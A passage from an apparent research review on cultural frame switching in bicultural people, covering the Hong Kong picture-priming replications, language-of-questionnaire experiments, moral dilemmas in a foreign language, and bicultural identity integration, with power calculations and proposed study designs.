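| Originals, 1997 | Students | 303 and 75 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2017 | Students in class | 369 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| 2, 2019 | Students online | 434 | −0.29 | 0.02 |
| 3, 2019 | Adults aged 30 and over | 330 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4, 2021 | Adults aged 18 to 39 | 565 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| 5, 2022 | People aged 18 to 25, in class and online | 451 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
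| 6, 2022 | Adults aged 18 to 65 | 522 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Six experiments pooled | | 2,671 | −0.035 | −0.036 |

The researchers designed each experiment to address a possible problem with the previous one. For the third, they recruited adults over 30 because they had grown up closer to the colonial period. From the fourth experiment on, they used the 2003 picture in which the front fish has its own colour. Letting participants choose between English and Chinese in some of the earlier experiments might have interfered with the pictures' effect, so the researchers used only English in the fifth and only Chinese in the sixth.

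The pooled effect on ratings has a standard error of 0.047, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.06. This rules out an average effect near the original 0.38. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales calculated that their experiments had a 70% to 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If an effect that large existed in all six samples, the chance of missing it every time would be about 1 in 30,000, so bad luck can't plausibly explain the failures.

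Two of the student samples even shifted significantly in the wrong direction. Students in the second experiment, and those who took part in class in the fifth, rated the fish as more internally motivated after Chinese pictures than after Western ones. Most of the theories allow for contrastive shifts like these. They may also mean that shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. An earlier study in Hong Kong had found opposite shifts in self-esteem, depending on how strongly participants felt Chinese. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales looked for this pattern in four of their experiments and did not find it. However, they measured how strong each cultural self was, not how compatible people felt the two were, and later researchers have linked this sense of compatibility to the direction of the shift.

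### Why the results might differ

The gap between the two papers is partly a matter of measurement. A *d* of 1.48 looks about four times as large as the original 0.38, but averaging ten answers removes much of the noise in any one of them, so the scores in Wang and colleagues' study spread very little and *d* came out high. Measured as a share of the whole scale, the difference between American and Chinese pictures was

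original students: 0.94 / 11 ≈ 9%

Wang and colleagues, Hong Kong: 0.54 / 4 ≈ 14%

Wang and colleagues, mainland: 0.37 / 4 ≈ 9%.

So the mainland students moved about as far along the scale as the original Hong Kong students had. The largest shift Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found in the expected direction was a third of a point on the 12-point scale, or 3% of its length, so a noisier scale doesn't explain why they found no effect.

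The original results may have been false positives. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think this unlikely, because several teams found similar effects afterwards, but it is not obvious that those studies are strong evidence.

Many of these experiments changed both the cue and the outcome, and that much freedom can let successes accumulate while failures stay unpublished. Oyserman and Lee's correction suggests that something similar happened in related research. One of the tasks in their meta-analysis derives from a classic priming study by Srull and Wyer, which replicated poorly. When many laboratories repeated it, the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) found a tiny shift in the expected direction on one measure and a tiny shift in the opposite direction on the other.

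Chance could therefore account for the 1997 results, which came from whole classes and from a group of 75. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the difference between the two groups of mainland students was about seven standard errors from zero, which is too large to come from chance or from a favourable choice of analysis. Something in the procedure changed the students' answers, but it is unclear whether it was a cultural frame.

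**Changed identities in Hong Kong.** Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales favour the explanation that Hong Kong has changed. They cite surveys in which the share of people aged 18 to 29 who called themselves Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, it fell from 41.6% to 29.8%. After the 2019 protests, many young people distanced themselves from customs such as Lunar New Year gatherings. Participants in the fourth experiment also felt more influenced by Western culture than by Chinese culture.

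These figures mostly describe identity, whereas the dynamic constructivist account depends on knowledge. A young woman in Hong Kong who no longer calls herself Chinese still knows how her grandparents explain people's behaviour, and a picture should be able to bring that to mind. The adults over 30 did not shift either, although they had grown up when the city was supposedly more bicultural. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales reply that people may need to keep living in a bicultural setting for the knowledge to stay accessible. But they also found no effect among participants who scored above the median on both their Chinese and their Western selves.

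The Hong Kong students in Wang and colleagues' study are a further difficulty, since they shifted more than anyone. The two papers may differ because they tested different kinds of students. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales excluded everyone who was not a local, 160 people in the fifth experiment alone. Wang and colleagues recruited through a mass email at a Hong Kong university and do not report where the students grew up. If many came from the mainland, we could infer little from their results about people from Hong Kong, but the mainland students' shift would still need explaining.

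**Outdated pictures.** Some of the icons may have lost their meaning. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales note that young people may not know Mr. Bean, or may not connect a cartoon of the Monkey King with Chinese culture. Wang and colleagues used other pictures, including Abraham Lincoln, Confucius, chopsticks and the American flag. I doubt that this explains much,

 because participants in the six experiments did more than look at pictures. In the first they wrote ten statements about American or Chinese culture, and in the others they described how the culture affected their daily lives. Someone who has just done that has the culture in mind, whether or not she recognised Mr. Bean. The writing could have caused a different problem, since people who are aware of a cue sometimes correct for it and move the other way.

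Online testing seems unlikely to explain the lack of an assimilative shift, although people at home may pay less attention than students in a classroom and lack the shared setting of the original experiments. Wang and colleagues also tested people online and found the largest effects of all, while Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found no assimilative shift in classrooms. In two of their online experiments, they also recorded how often participants switched to other browser tabs or applications, and those who rarely switched showed the same result.

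**Differences in the task.** Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales asked for a written explanation before the rating, and doing so may have weakened the influence of whatever came to mind first. That can't be the whole reason, because the explanations were written first and did not shift either. The fish task could still detect cultural differences. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 replication by Cao and co-workers that again found a difference between Chinese and American participants. Within Hong Kong, people in the fourth experiment who chose to answer in Chinese gave ratings about 1.5 points less internal than those who chose English. Because they chose the language themselves, this may reflect differences between the two groups rather than an effect of the language, but it shows that the scale can register a difference.

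Wang and colleagues' results may be due to how they worded their questions. Before the fish task, they asked participants which country each of the eight pictures symbolised. In one of the fish questions, participants then chose between describing a fish as "leading/independent from" the others and as "being chased/rejected by" them. Many people associate Americans with independence, so a student who had just named the United States eight times could have chosen the matching answer without seeing the fish any differently. The older adults answered the same questions and hardly shifted, which counts against this explanation if they knew the same stereotype. But students may be better at guessing what a questionnaire is about.

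The neutral group gives another reason for caution. Compared with neutral pictures, Chinese pictures moved the mainland students' answers by 0.69 and American pictures by only 0.37. One would expect the reverse, because mainland students live among Chinese symbols. Their Chinese frame should already be highly accessible, so Chinese pictures should add little to it, and American pictures should have more room to change their answers. Perhaps they knew too little about American culture for the pictures to bring much to mind, but then it is less clear that the experiment shows them to be bicultural.

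Overall, the evidence gives little support to the claim that pictures of a culture reliably change how people in Hong Kong explain behaviour. The six preregistered experiments are larger and more careful than the original ones, and social change doesn't easily explain several of their results. The mainland students' shift is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single study that was not preregistered and whose questions may have been leading.

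### What could decide between the explanations

Some of the work can be done without new participants, because both teams have made their data public. Anyone could check whether the shift in Wang and colleagues' study appears equally in all ten questions. If it is concentrated in the questions that mention independence or rejection, the students were probably matching their answers to a stereotype. If it is just as strong in the other questions, a change in how they saw the fish becomes more plausible.

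A joint experiment could test most of the remaining explanations. The two teams would recruit students in Hong Kong, record whether each had grown up there or on the mainland, and randomly assign them to one team's procedure or the other's. Within each procedure, half would see Chinese pictures and half American ones. Detecting an effect of 0.38 with 80% probability takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.38² ≈ 109

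people per group. With two procedures, two backgrounds and two sets of pictures, there would be eight groups and about 870 people, a third as many as Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales have already tested. If only students from the mainland shifted, under both procedures, the difference between the papers would lie in the people. If everyone shifted under Wang and colleagues' procedure and nobody did under the other, it would lie in the task. Telling apart two moderately different effects would take a larger sample.

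To separate internalised culture from stereotypes, the teams could also test people of the same age who know what Chinese people are supposed to think but have never lived among them. If the dynamic constructivist account is right, Chinese pictures should not change how these people see the fish. As a further check, the teams could ask about a physical event, where the answers should not shift.

Researchers cannot run experiments in the Hong Kong of 1997, so the explanation that the city has changed will stay hard to test directly. They could instead look for the effect in people who still move between two cultures every day, such as the children of Chinese immigrants in North America. If a preregistered experiment finds the effect in this group but not in people in Hong Kong, social change becomes a more plausible explanation.

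Neither of the 2025 papers measured values, so even a clear answer about the fish would not show whether pictures can change people's values. Researchers could add a question in which values compete, such as whether someone should turn down a job abroad to stay near an ageing parent. This question does not mention either culture, and both answers are easy to defend, so participants would have less reason to give the one they think the researchers want.

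## Experiments that change the language in which bilinguals answer

Researchers can cue a culture through the language of a questionnaire instead of with pictures of cultural symbols. They randomly assign bilingual people to answer the same questions in one language or the other, and compare the answers. The design is easy to apply to language models, since an experimenter only has to translate the prompt. The results are harder to interpret than those of picture experiments, because changing the language also changes the wording of the questions, the effort of reading them and the audience that participants have in mind.

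### Values, self-descriptions and personality

By 1980, the psychologist Michael Bond and his co-workers were giving Hong Kong students questionnaires in Chinese or English. Yang and Bond's early results went against frame switching, because the students gave more typically Chinese answers in English. Yang and Bond called this *ethnic affirmation*, because they thought a questionnaire in another group's language leads people to stress their own ethnicity. The opposite pattern, in which answers move towards the culture of the language, is called *cultural accommodation*. In the terms used for picture experiments, affirmation is a contrastive shift and accommodation is an assimilative one.

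Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, describe a later survey of Hong Kong managers that found accommodation. Managers who answered in English rated conformity and tradition as less important, and achievement and hedonism as more important, than those who answered in Chinese, which brought them closer to American managers. But Chen and Bond reported further evidence of ethnic affirmation in 2007.

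The results go in both directions, and the average effect is close to zero. *Am I doing better than you?* (Lee, Oyserman and Bond, 2010) cites a pooled language effect of *d* = 0.10 from the 2008 meta-analysis, with a confidence interval that includes zero. That is half the size of what is usually called a small effect.

The best-known exception is an experiment by Ross, Xun and Wilson (2002), who randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in Chinese or English. Those who used English described themselves more positively and reported higher self-esteem. They resembled Canadian-born students of Chinese and of European descent, who also answered in English. Those who used Chinese differed from all three groups and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. Such comparison groups are useful because every question has to be asked in some language, so a language experiment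 can't have a neutral condition, as a picture experiment can by showing clouds.

Lee and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found little effect because participants noticed the language and corrected for its influence, sometimes overcorrecting. They therefore worked at a Hong Kong university where both languages are common, so that neither would attract attention. In their first experiment, 99 students rated how well 46 traits described them compared with the average student there. Those using English rated themselves slightly more favourably (*d* = 0.29). In the second, 76 students wrote about a time they had resisted or given in to temptation. Those using English were more inclined to think an average student would have done worse (*d* = 0.54).

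The third experiment gave 174 students a maths test with too little time, then falsely told each student that they had got two answers right and that the others had averaged 3.7. The students rated how close they felt to the others on a 9-point scale. The average was 3.47 in English and 5.11 in Chinese (*d* = 0.92), as if the students using English were protecting their self-esteem by distancing themselves. Half the students had first ranked their personal values and explained why one mattered to them, an exercise meant to make people feel secure about their worth. Their averages were 4.27 in English and 4.55 in Chinese, and the difference was no longer significant.

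These effects are much larger than the pooled average, but the first two experiments are weak evidence. Lee and colleagues assigned languages to whole discussion sections, which raises the same problem as showing pictures to whole classes, and the first experiment had only four sections. They also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the first result would have a *p*-value of about 0.06, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

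In 2006, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and her co-workers tested whether bilinguals' personalities shift with the language they use. As Scientific American reported, 225 Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States and Mexico described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish. Ramírez-Esparza called the changes modest. According to *Hablo Inglés y Español*, a later study of how bilinguals see themselves, Americans score higher than Mexicans on all three traits, so the bilinguals' answers shifted towards the culture of the language they were using.

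In the largest of these experiments, Medvedev and colleagues measured behaviour. They recruited 2,065 bilingual people in India through a Facebook group for people preparing for competitive job exams, and randomly assigned them to instructions in Hindi or English. Participants had to say whether each image in a series showed a building, and could stop early without losing their basic pay. Some earned more for each additional batch of images, while others received only a message about what participants normally do. Among people instructed in Hindi, those offered extra pay did 27% more work than those who received the message. Among people instructed in English, the difference was 52%.

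The same researchers had found that money had a larger advantage over psychological incentives in the United States and Britain than in China, India, Mexico and South Africa, so the effect of English went in the expected direction. But English changed what people did with little effect on the motives they reported. Participants using English differed significantly on only one of seven questions about how they saw the task, agreeing more that they were working only for the money.

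### Translation, audience and ethnic affirmation

The simplest alternative to frame switching is that the translations are not equivalent. An item such as "I work hard" may be easier to agree with in one language than in the other. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported that careful analysis had excluded this explanation for the 2006 personality results. The match between the bilinguals' shift and national differences does not help exclude it, because Americans answered in English and Mexicans in Spanish. If the English items were easier to endorse by 0.2 points, Americans would outscore Mexicans by 0.2 points and bilinguals would score 0.2 points higher in English, even if personality did not differ between the countries or change with the language.

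Poor translation is a less likely explanation for the results of Lee and colleagues' third experiment. The students also rated how close they felt to their friends, and the language made no difference to these ratings. A poor translation of "close" should have affected them too, and it should have affected students who had done the values exercise as much as those who had not. Translation is also less likely to explain the results in India, where the outcome was the number of images people rated, although a clumsy Hindi version of the payment rules could have made the money less attractive.

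People may instead tailor their answers to the audience that the language implies. A questionnaire in English suggests an English-speaking reader, and a bilingual person may present the side of herself that such a reader would understand or approve of. Chen and Bond (2010), in *Two languages, two personalities?*, tested this by having Hong Kong bilinguals hold conversations as well as fill in questionnaires. The language of the conversation and the partner's ethnicity both affected the traits they displayed. So the audience matters, but the language seems to have some influence of its own.

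Chen and Bond think a second language brings to mind what people believe its speakers are typically like. This is close to frame switching, but, as with pictures, a stereotype would be enough to produce it. A bilingual person could act more outgoing in English without coming to value being outgoing. The experiment in India leaves the same uncertainty. Medvedev and colleagues point out that English, the main language of Indian higher education, may bring to mind professional life, achievement and prestige. English may also have suggested an employer who pays strictly by results, in which case working for the money is a sensible response to different circumstances.

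Researchers could reduce the audience's influence by telling all participants that the same bilingual psychologist will read their answers. If the answers still differed between languages, tailoring to the audience would be a less plausible cause. Researchers could also have participants answer privately and then guess how most English speakers and most Chinese speakers would answer. If only the guesses shifted with the language, that would show that the language had made a norm easier to call to mind without changing what people endorsed.

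Ethnic affirmation can't be the usual response, because it predicts the opposite of what happened to the Hong Kong managers and to the students in Canada. It may still occur in some people and hide the accommodation of others. Suppose that 60% of bilinguals move half a standard deviation towards the culture of the language and 40% move equally far away from it. The average shift is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10,

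the same as the pooled effect, although everyone has moved by five times as much. An average of 0.10 would also result if everyone moved by 0.10.

A contrastive shift doesn't have to come from ethnic feeling either. Under Lee and colleagues' correction account, anyone who notices the language and overcompensates would show one. If people are affirming their ethnicity, the shift should be largest in those who identify most strongly with their group. If they are correcting, it should be largest when the experimenter draws attention to the language, and should occur in the participants' own language as well as in the other group's.

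### Is the cueing automatic?

People can tailor their answers on purpose, whereas the dynamic constructivist account says that a cue can influence people without their intending it. Questionnaires are poorly suited to telling the two apart. Zhang, Morris and colleagues (2013), in *Heritage-culture images disrupt immigrants’ second-language processing through triggering first-language interference*, measured how well immigrants spoke English, since few would speak it badly on purpose.

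In the experiments mentioned earlier, Chinese faces and symbols made Chinese immigrants' English less fluent. The face did not affect European Americans this way, so it was not simply harder for everyone to talk to. The symbols disrupted speech even on topics unrelated to culture, which suggests that they did more than remind people of things they couldn't name in English.

Two further experiments traced the problem to the Chinese language. The Chinese word for pistachio translates literally as "happy nut". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Seeing pictures of home can make it harder to speak a foreign language*, 85 students who had been in the United States for about three months named such objects in English. They used more literal translations after seeing Chinese pictures than after seeing American or neutral ones. The students had nothing to gain from these mistakes, and Columbia Business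 School's *Can home culture images impair second language skills* notes that less fluent English could even hold back an immigrant's promotion.

Yang and Yang (2013), in *Does Bilingual Fluency Moderate the Disruption Effect of Cultural Cues on Second-Language Processing?*, objected that Zhang and colleagues measured fluency in words per minute, which ignores grammar, vocabulary and the pattern of pauses. They also noted that participants in one of the experiments on literal translations had to recognise the translated names, so they may have drawn on Chinese as a sensible strategy rather than automatically. Finally, Yang and Yang suspected that the effect occurs only in people with weak English, since highly proficient bilinguals are good at keeping one language from intruding on the other.

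The effect also appears in people who are not immigrants. In *Iconic Native Culture Cues Inhibit Second Language Production in a Non-immigrant Population*, Roychoudhuri, Prasad and Mishra (2016) had Bengali-English bilinguals in India name objects shown against a background picture. Participants named the objects in English more slowly when the background was a Bengali icon than when it was neutral. This makes it fairly plausible that cultural images are automatically linked to a native language, at least for some bilinguals.

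These experiments do not by themselves show that values switch automatically. They found that a cultural image made words more accessible, but for values to switch this way, a language would have to make a culture's values more accessible. The effect on words could also occur without participants endorsing anything. An immigrant who rejects everything she associates with the Great Wall could still stumble over her English after seeing a picture of it.

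### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

Even people with only one set of values may change their moral judgments when they switch languages. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma. A train is heading for five people, and someone on a bridge above the track can save them only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives.

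In their main experiment, 397 native Spanish speakers and 328 native English speakers read the dilemma in Spanish or English. None of the Spanish speakers had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country, so most had had little chance to absorb a second culture. The table shows how many in each group chose to push the man.

| Participants | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
|---|---|---|
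| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

A researcher who had tested only the Spanish speakers would have found a rise of 28 percentage points in English, and might have concluded that English activates a more utilitarian culture. But the English speakers became *less* utilitarian in English, by 22 points. Because Costa and colleagues tested both groups, it is possible to separate the effect of English from the effect of using a foreign language:

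effect of English: (28 − 22) / 2 = 3 percentage points

effect of a foreign language: (28 + 22) / 2 = 25 percentage points.

The 3 points could easily be due to chance. Everyone in a classroom used the same language, so the uncertainty is larger than one would expect from the number of participants. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by the culture associated with either language.

People reading a foreign language may understand less and answer more randomly, which would push a figure of 18% towards 50%. Costa and colleagues checked for this with a second dilemma, in which people can save the five by diverting the train towards one man. About 80% chose to divert it in each language, whereas random answers would have lowered the share in the foreign one. In Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian's *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), 13% of Italians approved of pushing the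 man when asked in Italian, compared with 36% in German and 43% in English.

Later research finds a smaller effect. The difference Costa and colleagues found, between 18% and 44%, is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.7. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average *d* of 0.23. For dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, it was 0.32, which would raise 18% to about 28%. They found no reliable effect in less personal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis with an even smaller effect. In *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) report inconsistent results from two preregistered studies.

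Fluency seems to reduce the effect. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, a foreign language raised utilitarian choices by 32 points among less proficient participants and by 20 among more proficient ones. *Not all bilinguals are the same*, a meta-analysis by Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), also found that more proficient people were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency affects responses to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones.

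Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotion. People usually learn their first language from their family and a later one at school, so a sentence about killing a man may be less disturbing in the later language. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, describe a more specific mechanism, in which a foreign language weakens both the rule against doing harm and the wish to save lives. In their made-up example for the footbridge dilemma, the rule has a strength of 10 and the wish has a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they become 7.5 and 6. The difference shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and more people choose to push. If both start at 8, both fall to 6 and people's choices don't change, as in the dilemma about diverting the train.

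On this account, people answering in a foreign language feel their own values less strongly rather than adopting those of its speakers. This is a problem for much of the evidence on frame switching, since English was usually the participants' second language. In the experiment in India, for instance, a message about what other people do may therefore have had less force in English. That would widen the gap between money and the message without any influence from Western culture. Lee and colleagues' largest effect is harder to explain this way. Weaker emotion should have made the students who used English less upset by their low score, but they were the ones who distanced themselves.

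The problem may also affect bicultural people, who use both languages in daily life, and not just classroom learners. Białek and colleagues interviewed 103 people in Tanzania whose first language was Chagga and who had picked up Swahili outside school. Participants judged a man who sacrificed one villager to save five, and rated him about 1.2 points more moral on a 10-point scale in Swahili than in Chagga. However, the researchers did not preregister the study, have the translation independently checked, or measure how well participants knew Swahili.

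A crossed design like Costa and colleagues' could separate the effect of cultural frames from that of using a foreign language in research on values. Researchers would recruit bicultural Chinese-English speakers, some with Chinese as their first language and some with English, and ask them about choices on which the two cultures differ. If language activates a cultural frame, both groups should give more typically Western answers in English. If the effect comes from using a foreign language, the two groups should shift in opposite directions. To also rule out translation effects, the researchers would need to show that people who know both languages but only one culture do not shift.

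*Bilinguismo Tardio y Personalidad en Adultos Argentinos y Estadounidenses* (2025) applies part of this design to personality. 72 Argentines and 59 Americans who had learned their second language late answered a long personality questionnaire in Spanish and English. Their native language had no significant effect on their profiles, but a comparison of two groups this small would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time.

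## Comparisons and surveys of bicultural people: who switches, who resists and who blends

The near-zero average shifts in the Hong Kong replications and in many language experiments may hide opposite shifts that cancel out. To test this, researchers need to predict which way each person will shift. Most have asked people how they feel about having two cultures. Fewer have asked how people came to have both, particularly whether their families mixed the two at home.

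### Measuring bicultural identity integration

Bicultural identity integration (BII) is the degree to which a person feels that their two cultural identities are compatible and combined, rather than opposed and separate. In the first measure, from 2002, Chinese Americans read a description of someone who keeps the two cultures separate, feels conflicted about them, and is "simply a Chinese who lives in America". They rated how true it was of them from 1 to 8, and those who rejected the description counted as high in BII.

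The description combines two questions, whether people feel conflict between their cultures and whether they keep them separate. A woman who happily speaks Mandarin with her parents and English with her friends keeps her cultures separate without feeling any conflict, so she has no good way to answer. Huynh, Benet-Martínez and Nguyen (2018), in *Measuring Variations in Bicultural Identity Across U.S. Ethnic and Generational Groups*, therefore developed a questionnaire that scores the two separately. Ten statements measure harmony as opposed to conflict, and people who agree that they feel torn between their cultures get a lower score. Seven statements measure blendedness as opposed to separation, such as "I feel part of a combined culture."

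Huynh and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 1,049 American students who described themselves as bicultural. A two-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model, although it met only two of the researchers' three standards of fit. The correlation between harmony and blendedness was 0.30. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of people above the median on harmony are below the median on blendedness, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. So people like the Mandarin speaker are common, and a single BII score describes them badly.

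Harmony and blendedness are also related to different traits and circumstances. In earlier research that Huynh and colleagues review, people scored lower on harmony if they were less emotionally stable or reported more discrimination. They scored higher on blendedness if they were more open to new experiences and lower if they lived in culturally limited surroundings. These links make BII harder to interpret as a cause, because researchers don't assign people to high or low BII. If people low in BII respond unusually to a cue, the reason could be anxiety or how others have treated them.

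BII also changes from moment to moment. In *The Malleability of Bicultural Identity Integration (BII)*, Cheng and Lee (2013) asked 174 Asian American students to list ten good experiences of being bicultural, ten bad ones, or nothing. Students who listed good experiences then felt that their cultures were more combined than students who listed bad ones did (*d* of about 0.65), and felt less conflict between them (about 0.40). Listing good or bad experiences of being online made no difference in a separate sample of 61 people, which suggests that the change did not come from mood alone. How well a person thinks her cultures fit together therefore depends partly on what is on her mind, as the dynamic constructivist account predicts for any other judgment.

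### Shifts towards and away from the cued culture

Benet-Martínez and three co-workers used the 2002 measure in three studies of Chinese Americans. Participants saw Chinese or American cues and then explained an ambiguous social event. Those high in BII gave more external explanations after Chinese cues and more internal ones after American cues, an assimilative shift. Those low in BII did the reverse. The pattern did not appear with cues unrelated to culture, so people low in BII were not simply reacting against every cue.

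People who scored high on identity integration switched in the same way as participants in the original Hong Kong experiments. If they had formed one mixed frame, the cues should have had no effect on them. This fits Benet-Martínez's point that people can regard their identity as a blend and still alternate. But the 2002 measure could not separate harmony from blendedness, so many of the high scorers may have felt little conflict without ever having thought of their cultures as blended. Zhang, Noels and colleagues (2017), in *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons*, hold that identity conflict is what predicts contrastive reactions.

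Aurelia Mok and Michael Morris (one of the 2002 researchers) explain these reactions as *reactance*, or resistance to perceived pressure. On this view, a Chinese American who feels torn between her two identities takes an American flag as a demand to be American, and responds in a more Chinese way. *Cultural chameleons and iconoclasts* (Mok and Morris, 2009) extended the research from attributions to the personality that bicultural people express, and again linked assimilation and reactance to how much conflict people felt between their identities.

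Mok and Morris (2010) studied creativity in *Asian-Americans' creative styles in Asian and American Situations*, because American norms encourage novelty more than East Asian norms do. They ran two experiments with divergent thinking tasks, in which people try to come up with many solutions to an open problem. Compared with Asian cues, American cues led Asian Americans high in bicultural identity integration (BII) to more novel solutions and those low in BII to less novel ones.

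Creativity is a useful outcome to measure because originality is hard to fake. Someone who wants to seem American can easily agree with an American value, but she can't have an original idea just by deciding to. She can, however, seem less original by keeping her stranger ideas to herself. The increase in creativity among people high in BII is therefore better evidence of a change in thinking than the decrease among people low in BII, who may have known that the situation called for original ideas and withheld them.

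Later experiments by the same pair suggest that resistance need not be deliberate. According to Columbia Business School's 2012 description, the pair used subliminal cues, which people see too briefly to notice, and attributed the contrastive shift to self-defence. People can't knowingly correct for a cue they haven't noticed, so this is evidence against the idea that contrastive shifts are always overcorrections. The self-defence explanation also fits a finding, cited by Huynh and colleagues, that people who feel more harmony worry less about losing either identity.

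In *Divided loyalties*, Cheng, Hanek and colleagues (2020) came closer to values by studying which side people favour when groups representing their two cultures compete. BII and cultural cues together predicted the preferences of Flemish-Belgian and Asian American participants. But favouring a group doesn't require sharing its values, since a person may cheer for her parents' country and disagree with most of what its people believe.

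Other results don't fit so well. Cheng and Lee describe a 2006 experiment in which people high in BII moved towards a culture after favourable stereotypes of it, while people low in BII moved towards it after unfavourable ones. If people low in BII were defending themselves against whichever culture the cue brought up, unfavourable stereotypes should have given them more reason to resist. Cheng and Lee suggest that people assimilate to cues that match their own experience, and that people low in BII have had more bad experiences of being bicultural. When researchers used food as the cue and measured how Asian American women felt about their bodies, the usual pattern reversed, with women high in BII shifting away from the cued culture and women low in BII shifting towards it. In research on susceptibility to stereotypes, BII predicted the responses of Asian Americans but not Hispanic Americans.

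These exceptions make it risky to use BII to explain a null result after the fact. If the direction of a shift depends on BII, on whether the cue is flattering and on what the researchers measure, they can explain almost any result. Many of the supporting studies also come from a small group of frequent collaborators, and most were done before preregistration became common in psychology.

It remains possible that opposite shifts cancelled out in the Hong Kong replications, since Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales did not measure BII. Their existing data would hardly reveal it. In the original experiment, each set of pictures moved the average rating about 0.19 standard deviations from the neutral group. If half of the participants had moved that far in one direction and half in the other, the standard deviation would have grown by a factor of

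√(1 + 0.19²) ≈ 1.02.

An increase of 2% is too small to notice in samples of a few hundred people.

A new experiment could settle the matter cheaply. Suppose that people above the median in BII shift by 0.38 towards the cued culture and people below it shift by 0.38 away from it. The two shifts then differ by 0.76. To detect this with 80% probability, researchers need about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.76² ≈ 54

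people in each of four groups, or roughly 220 in total. That is fewer than Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales tested in any of their six experiments. Researchers would have to measure BII well before showing the cues, because a questionnaire about cultural conflict is itself a cultural cue.

An even more informative study would change people's BII, perhaps with Cheng and Lee's memory task, and test whether the direction of the shift changes too. If feeling conflict causes contrastive shifts, people who have just listed ten bad experiences of being bicultural should be more likely to shift away from a culture when they see pictures of it. If they aren't, conflict may only be correlated with another cause, such as lasting wariness after years of discrimination.

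### Growing up with two cultures mixed at home

In the BII studies, both groups switched, but in opposite directions. The best evidence that some people don't switch at all comes from Lee Martin and Bo Shao's *Early immersive culture mixing* (2016). They proposed that switching depends on how a person first encountered their cultures. A child whose parents combine two cultures in everyday family life may never learn which habit belongs to which. Martin and Shao call people who grew up this way *innate multiculturals* and expected them to form a single hybrid frame. They expected separate frames in *achieved multiculturals*, who became multicultural in some other way, such as by moving abroad.

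Martin and Shao tested this with a quasi-experiment, which compares existing groups instead of assigning people to groups at random. Achieved multiculturals switched frames both in their attributions and in what they paid attention to, while innate multiculturals used one frame throughout. The innate multiculturals also described their cultural identities as more integrated, so their thinking matched their self-descriptions, unlike that of the Chinese Americans high in BII.

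Something other than upbringing may explain the difference. People from culturally mixed homes are also more likely to have parents of different backgrounds, to have been born in the country where they live, and to speak its main language best. Any of these could make them less responsive to a cue. Researchers could reduce the influence of these other factors by comparing siblings, such as an older sister who spent her early childhood in her parents' country of origin and a younger brother born after the family had moved and begun to mix customs.

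The missing effect is also what one would see if the cues were unreliable. Since the same cues moved the achieved multiculturals, they were evidently not useless. But a weak effect will often reach significance in one group and miss it in another by luck. Suppose that the true shift is 0.38 in both groups and that 50 people in each group see each set of cues. Each group then has about a 48% chance of showing a significant shift. The chance that the achieved multiculturals show one and the innate multiculturals don't is

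0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 25%.

The sample size here is only an illustration, but it shows why researchers need to test the difference between groups directly instead of comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. This is a serious concern for cultural priming, because Wang and colleagues found large shifts in Hong Kong, while Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found none.

Even if innate multiculturals have a single frame, it may not be a blend, because someone who has absorbed only the mainstream culture would also give the same answers under every cue. Martin, Shao and Thomas (2019) ran two studies of Chinese Australians in *The role of early immersive culture mixing in cultural identifications of multiculturals*. They found that people who had grown up with more mixing identified more with a hybrid culture and with Australian culture, but not more with Chinese culture. This fits blending,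 but it could also fit a mostly Australian frame in people who are fond of their mixed background.

To distinguish the two, researchers would need comparison groups of people with only one culture. In the made-up fish example from earlier, 30% of explanations are external in one culture and 70% in the other. An innate multicultural who has simply adopted the first culture should stay near 30% under either cue, while someone who blends the two equally would give about 50%. An answer outside the range of both cultures, which the transformative theory allows for, would be the clearest sign of blending.

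Martin's doctoral thesis contains two follow-up studies. In one, she compared participants with themselves rather than with each other, which removes the individual differences that make small shifts hard to see. In the other, she looked for frame switching in a work context. Her main findings again include a link between early mixing and a hybrid frame. All of this work comes from one small group of researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

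Early mixing may help to explain why a blended identity went with switching in the BII studies and with its absence in Martin and Shao's. Martin and colleagues found that early mixing predicted higher blendedness but had no clear link with harmony. Perhaps early mixing determines whether a person has separate frames at all, while harmony determines which way she moves if she has them. That would lead to the following predictions:

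| | Feels little conflict | Feels much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures mixed at home from early on | Little or no shift | Little or no shift |
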